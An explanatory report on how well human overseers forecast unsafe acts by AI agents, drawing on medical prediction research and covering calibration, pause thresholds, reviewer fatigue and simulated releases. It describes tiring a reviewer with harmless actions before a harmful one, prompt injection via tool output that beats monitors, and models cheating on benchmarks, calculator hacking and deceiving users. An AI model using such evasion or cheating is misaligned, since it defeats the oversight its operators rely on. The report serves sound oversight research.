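Doctors, nurses and psychiatrists have long predicted what will happen to individual patients, and researchers have compared many of these predictions with the outcomes. The closest parallel to an overseer is a psychiatric clinician judging whether a patient will be violent, because both must use a record and some observed behaviour to predict whether a harmful act will occur.

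### Predicting violence

Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner (1993), in *The accuracy of predictions of violence to others*, followed 357 patients whom staff in a psychiatric emergency department had judged likely to be violent in the next six months. They compared each with another patient of similar age and the same race, sex and admission status. Without this matching, staff might have done better than chance simply by picking young men.

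The researchers counted an incident as violent if a patient laid hands on another person or threatened someone with a weapon. They learned of incidents from the patients, people who knew them well, and official records. Of the patients whom staff expected to be violent, 53% were, compared with 36% of the others.

In 100 such pairs, staff would have flagged 53 of the 89 violent patients (60%) and left 64 of the 111 non-violent ones unflagged (58%). For a yes-or-no prediction, the AUC is the average of those two shares, here 0.59. For female patients, the staff did no better than chance. The auditors who looked for sabotage in AI research transcripts also had an AUC of 0.59.

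The matched design understates how useful the staff were, because it removed age and sex, which are legitimate clues. Staff may also have treated the patients they feared most, which would make some correct predictions look wrong. The design is still worth copying. An evaluator could pair runs that have the same task, tools and permissions to find out whether overseers notice anything about the agent's conduct or only know which tasks are dangerous.

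Mossman (2000), in *Assessing the Risk of Violence*, quotes John Monahan's conclusion from about two decades before that psychiatrists and psychologists were right in no more than one in three predictions of violence. Lidz and colleagues' figure of 53% is higher, but the base rate could explain much of the difference. In their matched sample, patients predicted to be violent had about 1.4 times the overall odds of violence. If only 20% of patients were violent, equally skilled staff would be right in 26% of such predictions. Mossman (1994), in *Assessing Predictions of Violence*, complained that measures of accuracy that ignore base rates had held back the debate.

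#### Structured instruments

Psychiatric services now often use structured instruments, which tell the assessor what to look for and how to rate it. One of the most widely studied, the HCR-20, has 20 items about a person's history, current condition and future circumstances. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of 36 instruments, covering 10,460 people discharged from secure hospitals. The four instruments with enough good data had average AUCs between 0.64 and 0.72 for violent reoffending.

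These figures are higher than the emergency staff's 0.59, but they don't prove that structure helped. Some of the instruments' accuracy could have come from patients' age and sex, and the instruments were predicting a different outcome in different patients. The ten historical items of the HCR-20 alone had an average AUC of 0.72, while the full instrument had 0.69. The margins of error overlap, but there is no sign that the items about the present and future improved accuracy.

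An AUC of 0.70 is less useful than it sounds. Ogonah and colleagues cite a rate of about 12% for violent reconviction within two years of discharge. Suppose that 120 of 1,000 patients will be reconvicted, and that an instrument with an AUC of 0.70 gives scores that follow bell curves of equal width for the patients who will be reconvicted and those who won't. If the hospital flags the 200 patients with the highest scores, about 50 of them will be reconvicted, and so will about 70 of the 800 it didn't flag. Mossman calls it an apparent paradox that reasonably accurate instruments may have little practical value.

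Violence prediction therefore has weak discrimination, and researchers know very little about its calibration because only one of the 50 studies reported any measure of it. Most of the studies also counted only new offences, so an instrument that matched the reconviction rate would still underestimate how many people were violent. Newer models may do better. In *Violence risk prediction in psychiatry*, Fazel (2026) calls their results promising but wants more research on whether they improve decisions.

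### How long a patient will live

Doctors who care for dying patients tend to overestimate how long those patients will live. Christakis and Lamont asked doctors to predict the survival of each patient they were referring to a hospice. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* reports that, for 468 patients, the median predicted survival was 77 days and the median actual survival was 24. *Predicting life expectancy with a long short-term memory recurrent neural network* reports that only 20% of the predictions were right to within a third.

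Much of this is a calibration error. The middle half of the predictions ran from 28 to 133 days, and the middle half of the actual survival times ran from 12 to 58. Dividing every prediction by 3.2 would bring the predicted range down to about 9 to 42 days, not far from the actual one. It wouldn't correct a doctor's mistakes about which patients would live longest, because it leaves the order of the predictions unchanged.

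The correction wouldn't work everywhere, though. In the review's table of 17 studies, clinicians overestimated median survival by 93 days in one study and underestimated it by 86 days in another. A hospital that divided its doctors' estimates by 3.2 because of the hospice study might make those estimates less accurate.

Clinicians also predict too few imminent deaths. *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* reports on 1,833 patients with incurable cancer. When doctors predicted death within a week, they were right 77% of the time, but they predicted only 37% of the deaths that occurred in that period. Together, these figures imply that doctors made about 48 such predictions for every 100 deaths. The nurses' figures were almost the same. A manager who checked only the predictions of death would rate these clinicians highly, because the deaths they failed to predict would not be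 counted.

In the "surprise question", clinicians say whether they would be surprised if a patient died in the next 12 months. *Timely community palliative and end-of-life care* cites a review in which 37% of the patients whose deaths would not have surprised clinicians did die. This does not necessarily mean the clinicians judged poorly, because someone might be unsurprised by an event with a 20% chance. Likewise, an overseer who says "I wouldn't be surprised if it broke the rule" might think the chance is only 20%.

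Doctors may predict survival better when asked about a group of similar patients than about one patient. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) had cancer specialists estimate how long 90%, 50% and 10% of patients like the one in front of them would live. The estimates were well calibrated. For example, 10% of patients died sooner than the specialists had estimated for the worst-off tenth. But these 102 patients lived for a median of 12 months, much longer than the hospice patients, so the wording of the question may not explain the better estimates. Researchers could easily test the wording with overseers by asking how many of 100 runs like this one would end in an unsafe act.

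*The SUPPORT Prognostic Model* (Knaus et al., 1995) compared doctors with a statistical model at predicting whether seriously ill patients in five American hospitals would survive for 180 days. On new patients, the model's AUC was 0.78. The doctors discriminated equally well but were slightly less well calibrated. Combining the two sets of predictions raised the AUC to 0.82, so each contained information that the other lacked. Doctors can tell which seriously ill patients are in the most danger, even when they greatly overestimate how long patients will live.

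### Before and after a test

Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, gave 553 primary care practitioners, most of them doctors, descriptions of four patients and asked them to estimate the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel worked out the correct ranges for these probabilities from published evidence. The table gives the practitioners' median answers, with the correct ranges in brackets.

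| Suspected disease | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (below 0.05%) |
| Poor blood supply to the heart | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.1%) |

Every median estimate is too high. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* also found overestimation among 414 doctors in Istanbul, using six scenarios.

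A practitioner's estimate of the probability of disease after a test can be wrong because they started from the wrong probability or misjudged the test. To separate the two errors, Morgan and colleagues divided each practitioner's odds of disease after the test by their odds before it. This gives the likelihood ratio the practitioner implicitly used. It should equal the chance of that test result in people with the disease divided by its chance in people without it.

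For a positive mammogram, the practitioners' median likelihood ratio was 44, while the evidence supported 13 to 33. Applying their ratio to the correct starting probability of 0.25% gives 10%, slightly above the correct range. Applying a reasonable ratio of 20 to their starting probability of 5% gives 51%, almost exactly their estimate. Most of the error therefore came from the starting probability. For the heart test, by contrast, their ratio was 21 when it should have been between 2.0 and 2.7, so they greatly overestimated how much a positive result should raise the probability. Overall, Morgan and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to the starting probabilities.

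This is a failure of calibration. The survey provides little evidence about discrimination because everyone judged the same four invented patients, although the practitioners correctly rated pneumonia as the most likely disease and breast cancer as the least. About half were still in training, and many worked in academic hospitals, where patients are sicker than average. They may have been giving roughly the right base rate for sicker patients than the survey described. One participant objected that practitioners don't do medicine by estimating probabilities.

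An evaluator can use the same method to find out where an overseer goes wrong. Suppose an overseer gives a run a 10% chance of an unsafe act, sees the agent hit a permission error, and raises the forecast to 50%. The odds have gone from 1:9 to 1:1, so the overseer has multiplied them by nine. If such errors occurred in 60% of past unsafe runs and 30% of safe ones, the correct multiplier is two. With a 2% base rate of unsafe runs, the forecast should have gone from 2% to about 4%. This overseer needs to learn both the base rate and how common permission errors are in safe runs.

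Doctors expected too much disease in this survey and too few deaths in the hospice study. Clinicians therefore have no general tendency towards alarm or reassurance, so this evidence gives a manager no reason to assume that overseers lean either way.

### Judgement against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. According to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, Meehl reviewed twenty studies, on subjects including academic performance and parole violations, and found that the formulas consistently did better. Clinical psychologists reacted with hostility and disbelief.

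Later reviews supported Meehl, but the advantage they found for mechanical prediction was modest. Grove and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, compared the two methods in 136 studies of health and behaviour. They counted a prediction as mechanical if it was fully reproducible and needed no expert interpretation, according to *Interest of a Joint Use of Two Diagnostic Tools of Burnout*. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. The methods roughly tied in 65 studies, the formula was clearly better in 63, and the clinicians were clearly better in eight. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, found that statistical methods had a 13% advantage over mental health practitioners in the most rigorous set of studies.

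Formulas have the advantage of consistency. Researchers can fit a formula to a person's past judgements to estimate how much weight that person usually gives each fact, then use the formula in the person's place. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* collects comparisons of such formulas with the people they imitate. In one, nine physicians estimated the chance of coronary artery disease from five facts about each patient, and the formula's correlation with the later test results was 0.07 higher than theirs. The formula had no information that the physicians lacked, but it applied the same weights to every patient. The advantage is small and not universal. A formula fitted to 40 general practitioners' decisions about antidepressants agreed with an expert slightly less well than the practitioners did.

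The best objection to formulas is that they miss rare facts that settle a case. Meehl's example was a person who goes to the cinema every week but has just broken a leg. A formula based on past habits will predict another visit, but anyone who sees the cast will expect the person to stay home. An agent that has just found an administrator's password may be a similar case, if no earlier run contained such a password.

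Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that people who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions, and end up less accurate than if they had always followed it. If a formula's yes-or-no predictions are right 80% of the time, reversing some of them improves accuracy only if more than half of the reversed predictions were wrong. The person must therefore pick out cases in which the formula fails more than two and a half times as often as usual.

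When an overseer changes a formula's probability, the size of the change determines how common unsafe acts must be for the expected Brier score to improve. Raising 1% to 90% improves it only if more than about 45% of such runs end in an unsafe act. Raising 1% to 10% improves it if more than 5.5% do. A team can let overseers overrule a formula, record both probabilities each time, and find out within a few months whether the overseers' exceptions were more accurate than the formula. If the same exception recurs, the team can add it to the formula.

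It is uncertain how far these results apply to overseers. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* warns that they are hard to apply even to clinical practice, because many reviews mix medicine with fields such as finance and education. A formula also needs many past cases that resemble the new one. Agents change quickly and find new ways to misbehave, so overseers may see more cases than clinicians do in which an unusual fact justifies overriding the formula. The results are still evidence against relying on overseers' own sense of whether they need help. *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* observes that many practitioners ignore formulas because they don't think their own decisions are poor.

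### Why medicine keeps rechecking its models

The probabilities from statistical models often become inaccurate when the patients change. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that a good result in one hospital shows only how well the model worked there at that time, because patients and the way staff measure things differ between hospitals and change over time.

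Researchers checked EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, on 317,292 operations performed in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Patients' records showed them as older and sicker than before, while surgery and aftercare had improved. The overestimate grew from a factor of 1.4 to 2.7, but the AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the growing error.

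Calibration can vary just as much between places. When researchers tested one model of deaths from COVID-19 on patients from 16 countries, about 65 died for every 100 deaths the model predicted. For a new group of patients, Van Calster and colleagues give a range of 23 to 189 deaths per 100 predicted, so a hospital adopting the model couldn't know in advance whether it would predict too many deaths or too few.

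Discrimination is usually more stable, but it can fall sharply if a model has learned the wrong clues. One AI system detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex, pain and other characteristics, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the images on factors such as scanner type and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, close to chance. The system had been relying on differences in how the hospital handled patients with suspected fractures. Similarly, an overseer who has learned that trouble comes from one team's tasks could have a high AUC, then lose it when that team gets a different agent.

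Improving the measurements a model uses can make its predictions worse, because the model learned from the old measurements. The same problem applies to overseers whose tools change. If a new transcript viewer makes suspicious commands easier to see, overseers' forecasts of misbehavior may rise even though the agent behaves as before. Any correction based on their old forecasts will then be wrong.

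Van Calster and colleagues recommend a local study before a hospital starts using a model, followed by regular monitoring and updates. In their 2019 work on calibration, they suggest first adjusting the calibration intercept, which moves all the probabilities up or down together, and re-estimating the whole model only if there are enough local data. In their 2025 guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, they say every evaluation should report the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the probabilities given to patients with and without the event. Few hospitals seem to keep checking their models. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* notes that only a few studies have tested such models after they went into use.

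### When a new model version arrives

A team that receives a new version of its agent is like a hospital that adopts a prediction model developed on other patients, because the team's overseers learned their probabilities from runs of the earlier version.

Suppose overseer B from earlier, whose forecasts matched a 2% base rate, starts watching a version of the agent that acts unsafely in 0.5% of runs. If the new runs look much like the old ones, B will again forecast a total of about 20 unsafe acts in 1,000 runs, but only about five will happen. B may still be just as good at spotting the dangerous runs. Dividing B's odds by four would lower the 20% forecasts to about 6% and the 0.85% forecasts to about 0.2%, so the average forecast would roughly match the new rate.

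The right divisor is hard to estimate quickly. Five unsafe acts in 1,000 runs are compatible with an expected number from 1.6 to 11.7, so B's forecasts could be too high by a factor of 1.7 to 12. Five acts are also too few to show whether B still discriminates as well as before, since the measured AUC would have a margin of error of roughly ±0.2. At this rate, collecting even 100 unsafe acts would take 20,000 runs, and another version might be released before then.

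The team can rerun an agent on the same task, which a hospital cannot do with a patient. Before the release, it can run the new version many times on each of the tasks where the old one misbehaved most, and compare how often the two versions misbehave. It can then tell overseers the new base rate for each kind of task, the number that practitioners in Morgan and colleagues' study most often got wrong. It can also collect enough unsafe runs to measure discrimination before anyone relies on the forecasts. The team still needs to check these test results against live runs.

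A software release also changes the population much more abruptly than anything that happened to EuroSCORE, whose errors grew over a decade. Every run may come from the old version on Monday and the new one on Tuesday. Because the change is abrupt, the team knows its date and can score forecasts about each version separately. It should do the same when someone changes the agent's tools, permissions or standing instructions.

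Discrimination may not survive for agents as it usually does in medicine. In the small experiment on cheating described earlier, telling the model that it was in a benchmark hardly changed how often Fable 5.1 cheated, but made Fable 5.2 cheat far less. An overseer who had learned from the older version to ignore that sentence would have missed one of the best clues to what the newer one would do. Recalibration can't fix this, so a team should check the AUC as well as the total number of predicted acts after each release. If the AUC has fallen, overseers need to study transcripts from the new version, including some that ended badly, before the team relies on their forecasts again.

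## Setting the probability at which to act

A team with usable forecasts has to decide how high a forecast must be before someone pauses the run. This action threshold depends on how much harm a needless pause causes and how much a justified one prevents.

### From costs to a threshold

Let h be the cost of a needless pause and g the gain from a justified one. If the chance of an unsafe act is p, pausing gains g with probability p and loses h with probability 1 − p. It is therefore worthwhile when pg is greater than (1 − p)h, which means when

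p > h / (h + g).

Suppose that pausing a coding agent takes 12 minutes of an engineer's time, and repairing the damage from an unsafe act takes five hours. A justified pause then saves a net 288 minutes, and the threshold for pausing is a 12/300, or 4%, probability of an unsafe act.

Pausing wastes more time if the agent is halfway through moving a live database, because the engineer has to undo the work and start again. If pausing would waste two hours and an unsafe act would waste 20, the threshold for pausing is 2/20, or 10%.

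Both calculations assume that a pause always prevents the unsafe act. If the engineer who checks paused runs lets half of the dangerous ones continue, the 4% threshold doubles to 8%. For treatments that prevent only some bad outcomes, *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives a general rule that divides the harm of treatment by the share of those outcomes it prevents. The rule suits overseers because they forecast the event that the pause is meant to prevent, whereas a doctor diagnosing an infection estimates the chance that the patient already has it.

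A team may also have a less disruptive option than pausing. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for doctors, one for ordering a test and a higher one for treating without it. In the database example, suppose a second reader can check a transcript in ten minutes and correctly classifies 80% of unsafe runs and 80% of safe ones. The policy with the lowest expected loss is then to let the run continue below about 4%, ask the second reader between 4% and 28%, and pause immediately above 28%.

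*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a similar threshold for AI agents that must choose between acting and asking a person, and proves that any other threshold adds avoidable loss. Biased forecasts have the same effect as a misplaced threshold. Overseer C from the earlier example gave odds about six times too high, so a team that paused whenever C said 4% would be pausing at an actual probability of about 0.7%.

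Managers may find it hard to put a number on the harm from a data leak. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, suggest asking doctors how many biopsies they would do to find one dangerous cancer. A urologist who answers ten has a threshold of 10%. In their example, the urologist also rules out thresholds below 5%, roughly the rate of such cancers among all 70-year-olds, and above 20%, where few patients would refuse a biopsy. A manager could say how many runs they would pause to stop one leak, then give the highest and lowest numbers a sensible colleague might choose.

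### Net benefit and decision curves

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a way to compare forecasts by the decisions they lead to. Their measure, net benefit, is

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t),

where t is the threshold, N the number of runs, TP the number of unsafe runs the team would pause and FP the number of safe runs it would pause. The factor t/(1 − t) is an exchange rate between the two kinds of pause. At a 4% threshold it is 1/24, so 24 needless pauses cancel out one justified pause.

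Overseers A, B and C forecast the same 1,000 runs, 20 of which were unsafe. A gave every run a 2% chance of being unsafe. B gave 20% to a group of 60 runs, 12 of which were unsafe, and 0.85% to the other 940. C gave 60% to the same group of 60 and 5% to the rest.

| Forecasts used | Runs paused at 10% | Net benefit at 10% | Runs paused at 4% | Net benefit at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
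| Overseer B | 60 | 0.0067 | 60 | 0.0100 |
| Overseer C | 60 | 0.0067 | 1,000 | −0.0208 |
| None (pause every run) | 1,000 | −0.0889 | 1,000 | −0.0208 |

At a 10% threshold, C's poor calibration does no harm because C's forecasts are on the same side of the threshold as B's. At 4%, the team would pause every run if it followed C's forecasts, which is worse than pausing none.

B's net benefit of 0.010 is equivalent to stopping ten unsafe runs per 1,000 without any needless pauses. In the coding example, stopping an unsafe run saves 288 minutes, so B saves the team 48 hours per 1,000 runs, while C loses the team 100 hours.

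B's net benefit is lower at the 10% threshold, but B saves more time there. In the database example, each justified pause saves 18 hours, so B saves 120 hours in total. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* that net benefits at different thresholds can't be compared or combined without further assumptions.

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. B's curve is above zero at every threshold below 20%. Acting on C's forecasts does more harm than good at thresholds between 2% and 5%, where it means pausing every run, and between 20% and 60%, where it means pausing the 60 high-risk runs even though too few of them are unsafe to justify it. Recalibrating C's forecasts would give C the same curve as B.

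The team shouldn't use the decision curve to choose its threshold. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, call doing so a common and fundamental misunderstanding. If a pause takes 12 minutes and an unsafe act loses five hours, the team shouldn't use a 10% threshold just because C's curve looks good there.

Acting on an accurate monitor's alarms can still be worse than never intervening. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied software that predicts when a simulated robot arm will fail at a task. The monitors passed standard measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 verdicts, but acting on their alarms did not improve on never intervening in any of 15 comparisons. Stopping a failing robot early saved only a little time, while stopping a successful one meant starting again. Even a detector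 that spotted every failure immediately would be worth acting on only if it raised false alarms on no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts. By contrast, at the 4% threshold, Overseer B could raise false alarms on 29% of safe runs before the net benefit fell to zero, because an unsafe act does so much more harm than a pause.

#### The cost of reading

These figures don't count the time the overseer spends reading transcripts. Vickers and colleagues suggest subtracting a "test harm", which is 1 divided by the largest number of cases someone would be willing to test to find one true case if the test were perfect. If reading a transcript takes ten minutes and stopping an unsafe act saves 288 minutes, reading is worthwhile for at most about 29 transcripts per unsafe act. The test harm is then 1/28.8, or 0.035, and subtracting it changes B's net benefit from 0.010 to -0.025.

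Even a perfect overseer would have a net benefit of only 0.020 before subtracting reading time, so reading every transcript isn't worthwhile in this example. To break even, B would have to read each one in under three minutes. In the database example, where unsafe acts do more harm, B would have about seven minutes per transcript. A team that already reads the transcripts for another reason can leave reading time out of the calculation.

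### Does the Brier score measure usefulness?

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, argue that the Brier score can favour the wrong test when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. In their main example, 20% of patients have a condition that is easy to treat but fatal if missed. A sensitive test catches 95% of cases and correctly clears 50% of healthy patients, while a specific test catches 50% and clears 95%. Doctors should prefer the sensitive test. But if a positive result counts as a forecast of 100% and a negative result as 0%, the sensitive test has the worse Brier score, 0.41 against 0.14. Net benefit at a 5% threshold correctly ranks the sensitive test higher, at 0.169 against 0.098. Treating everyone without a test has a net benefit of 0.158, which is also higher than the specific test's.

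Assel and Vickers (2025) found a similar problem with F1 in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*. In a cancer example where doctors would want a sensitive test, F1 ranked a more specific one higher.

The same thing happens with the three overseers. A has a better Brier score than C, but at a 10% threshold only C's forecasts stop any unsafe runs. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) gives an example that shows why. If the true risk is 10%, a forecast of 0% has a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 25% because it is closer to the truth. But a team with a 4% threshold should pause the run, and only the 25% forecast would lead it to do so.

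Assel and colleagues object to using the Brier score to decide whether doctors should rely on a model, or which of two models they should use. They don't object to it as a general measure of forecasts, and have used it themselves in the early stages of building models. Hoessly likewise distinguishes closeness to the true risks from clinical usefulness, and recommends reporting measures of both.

The best case for a measure like the Brier score is that teams often don't know their exact threshold, or share forecasts with others who lose different amounts from missed events and pauses. The same overseer might watch agents for a group running disposable experiments and for one that handles payments. Net benefit gives every justified pause a value of 1, even though a group that loses more by pausing gains less from each one. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Consequentialist Critique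 of Binary Classification Evaluation* that this makes average net benefit across such users hard to interpret. They prefer to fix the loss from a missed event and let the loss from intervening vary, as the Brier score does when it averages losses over all thresholds.

Flores and colleagues agree with Assel and colleagues that many of those thresholds are implausible. They propose a Brier score that covers only thresholds from a to b. The evaluator raises any forecast below a to a, lowers any above b to b, and calculates the Brier score. The evaluator then subtracts the score that perfect forecasts would get after the same adjustment and divides the result by b − a. For thresholds from 4% to 10%, B scores 0.022, C 0.033 and A 0.037, where lower is better. C now scores better than A because C's forecasts are useful over most of that range.

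Flores and colleagues' medical example is tamoxifen, a drug that some women take to prevent breast cancer. Experts have recommended it at estimated risks of 1.66%, 2% and 3%. Of the four models that Flores and colleagues compared, the one they had tuned to a 2% threshold had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others, but the best score over the range from 1.66% to 3%.

Millard and colleagues show that, at any single threshold, the forecaster with the higher net benefit also has the lower corresponding Brier loss. A team that knows its threshold can therefore use net benefit, which is easier to explain in hours or incidents. An organisation whose teams have different thresholds should use the bounded score and check the decision curves to see whether any team would be worse off.

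### When reviewers run out of attention

The cost calculation treats each pause as a separate decision, but the same few people may have to check all the paused runs. If the threshold is so low that more runs are paused than they can check, they may become less careful.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) modelled this with a simulated reviewer who gets tired. Software scored the risk of 125 actions by a coding agent, many chosen because they were hard to judge, and sent those above a threshold to the reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes for a fixed number of reviews, after which reliability fell by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%.

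| Reviews before tiring | Share of actions sent for review in the safest policy | Dangerous actions let through by that policy | Dangerous actions let through if all are reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, sending more actions for review reduces the number of dangerous ones let through, but only up to a point. Beyond that point, the reviewer's mistakes outweigh the benefit of reviewing more actions.

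This result comes from a simulation in which Turan assumed how fast the simulated reviewer would tire, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from that assumption. All the experiments used the same 125 actions, which Turan labelled alone. The model also overstates how accurate fresh reviewers are, since real reviewers make mistakes even before they tire.

Still, the model shows how much fatigue could matter. Suppose a reviewer who tires after 50 reviews checks the runs that B and C flag at a 4% threshold, and the unsafe runs are spread evenly among those flagged. B flags 60 runs, 12 of them unsafe, and the reviewer recognises nearly all 12. C flags all 1,000 runs, including all 20 unsafe ones, but the reviewer recognises only about five of the 20, so the team stops fewer unsafe runs with C's forecasts than with B's.

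An attacker could exploit this by tiring the reviewer with harmless actions before taking a harmful one. Turan simulated such an attack on a reviewer who tired after 25 reviews. When the software sent 88% of harmless actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the harmful one a 40% chance of approval. When it sent 26%, the attacker needed about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer began to miss anything.

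Nobody has measured this fatigue curve for people reviewing AI agents. A team could estimate its own by inserting test transcripts at different points in a shift and checking whether reviewers miss more of them after a heavy load. If they do, each needless pause takes 12 minutes of the engineer's time and also makes reviewers more likely to miss the next dangerous run. The team should include that added risk in h, which raises the threshold.

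### Checking the threshold on separate data

Some teams choose a threshold to limit false alarms instead of deriving it from how bad each kind of error would be. They need to choose it on one set of runs and test it on another, because it may fail on new runs. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), an audit of alarms in four settings, shows that such a threshold can fail badly on new runs even when the monitor ranks cases well.

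Gao tested monitors that read an AI model's internal activity. In one test, on the AgentDojo benchmark, text was planted in a tool's output to trick an agent into pursuing an attacker's goal. One monitor had an AUC of 0.92 for predicting whether the attack would succeed. Gao set its threshold on separate data to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, and it caught none of the 38 cases in which at least one attack succeeded. Two other monitors had thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms, but they raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of test cases.

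The test had two fewer successful-attack cases than Gao had required in advance, and it used one small model. In two other settings, monitors with AUCs of 0.96 and 0.93 caught 64% and 72% of the target cases at the 5% setting. Gao concludes that a good ranking doesn't show that an alarm will work. An evaluator also has to set the threshold on independent data, then check its false alarms and detections on new cases.

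If a team sets the threshold at the highest forecast given to any of n independent safe runs, the chance that more than 5% of new safe runs will exceed it is at most 0.95<sup>n</sup>. To get that chance below 5%, the team needs at least 59 safe runs, each from a different task. Another of Gao's tests had only 23 independent safe cases, so the procedure set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms. Gao points out that the lack of false alarms was therefore not a success.

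A team can set its threshold without data by weighing the harm from each kind of error, but it does need calibrated forecasts. It should check the number of pauses and the net benefit on runs it didn't use for recalibration.

The team must also decide whether its false-alarm limit applies to each forecast or to the whole run. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false-alarm risk as the chance that a safe sequence triggers an alarm at any step. An overseer who updates the forecast every tenth tool call makes ten forecasts in a 100-call run, and any of them can trigger a pause. If each forecast has a 5% chance of a false alarm, independent of the others, the overseer will needlessly pause about 40% of safe runs. One person's successive forecasts will usually be similar, so the real figure could be much lower, but the team can find it only by counting how many safe runs were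 paused at least once.

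## Comparing overseers with simulations, classifiers and AI forecasters

An overseer's score is hard to judge without a cheaper forecaster's score on the same runs. Overseer B, for example, improved on a constant 2% forecast by 22% under the log score (0.076 against 0.098). That improvement is worth paying for if no software can match it, but not if a program that counts words does as well.

An evaluator should score at least three baselines on B's runs: the base rate for each kind of task, a simple text classifier trained on older transcripts, and a capable AI model given the same prefix and question as B. No baseline should receive any part of a run after the point where B stops reading. The evaluator should train the classifier on tasks that aren't in the test, or it may only recognise the tasks on which the agent often misbehaves. The evaluator should also recalibrate each baseline on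 separate runs. Otherwise an AI model whose odds are six times too high will look as bad as overseer C, however well it picks out the dangerous runs.

### Simulating a release

When overseers forecast a rate, their strongest rival is a simulation of the agent's release. Williams and colleagues forecast the behaviour of new ChatGPT models in five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one just after a user's message.
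2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have an AI auditor search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and have GPT-5 label every reply. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare the rates.

They did this for 20 categories, ranging from sexual content to deceiving users about tools. The same graders produce both the forecast and the outcome, so the comparison tests how well the simulation predicts their verdicts. If the graders overlook a kind of deception, it will be missing from both rates.

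OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 and notes that errors in the tail can be roughly ten times larger. The median error does little harm to someone who uses the forecast as a base rate. If the true rate is 2% and an overseer forecasts 3% for every run, the expected log score is only 2% worse than with the true rate. If the forecast is too low by a factor of 21, as it was for calculator hacking, the score is 43% worse, which would cancel an advantage like B's.

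When the rate of a category of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual alternative is a set of prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases where the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed this much, the simulation got the direction right in 12 and the prompts in seven. Three of the prompts' six failures concerned extremism, where they drew no violations from any of the models and so gave no direction.

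For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also tried assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the previous release. This much simpler method scored slightly better than the simulation on average, although the simulation had the better log score in 11 of the 20 categories. The simulation's miss on calculator hacking is enough to explain its worse average. Going by the published rates, that miss added about 0.0007 to the simulation's total score, and the simulation lost by about 0.00065 over all 20 categories. The simulation's forecasts were closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Any forecaster of a new version should therefore have to beat the previous version's rate, although that baseline will fail when the new version behaves differently.

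The team fixed these forecasts before looking at the outcomes, though it had improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out. Little separated the simulation from the baseline, and the simulation was narrowly ahead until the team corrected a transcription error in the baseline.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own release and compared those replies with the real ones. Any difference had to come from the simulated environment. Without these differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Most of the largest errors may therefore be engineering faults, which OpenAI expects to be easier to address than changes in what users ask.

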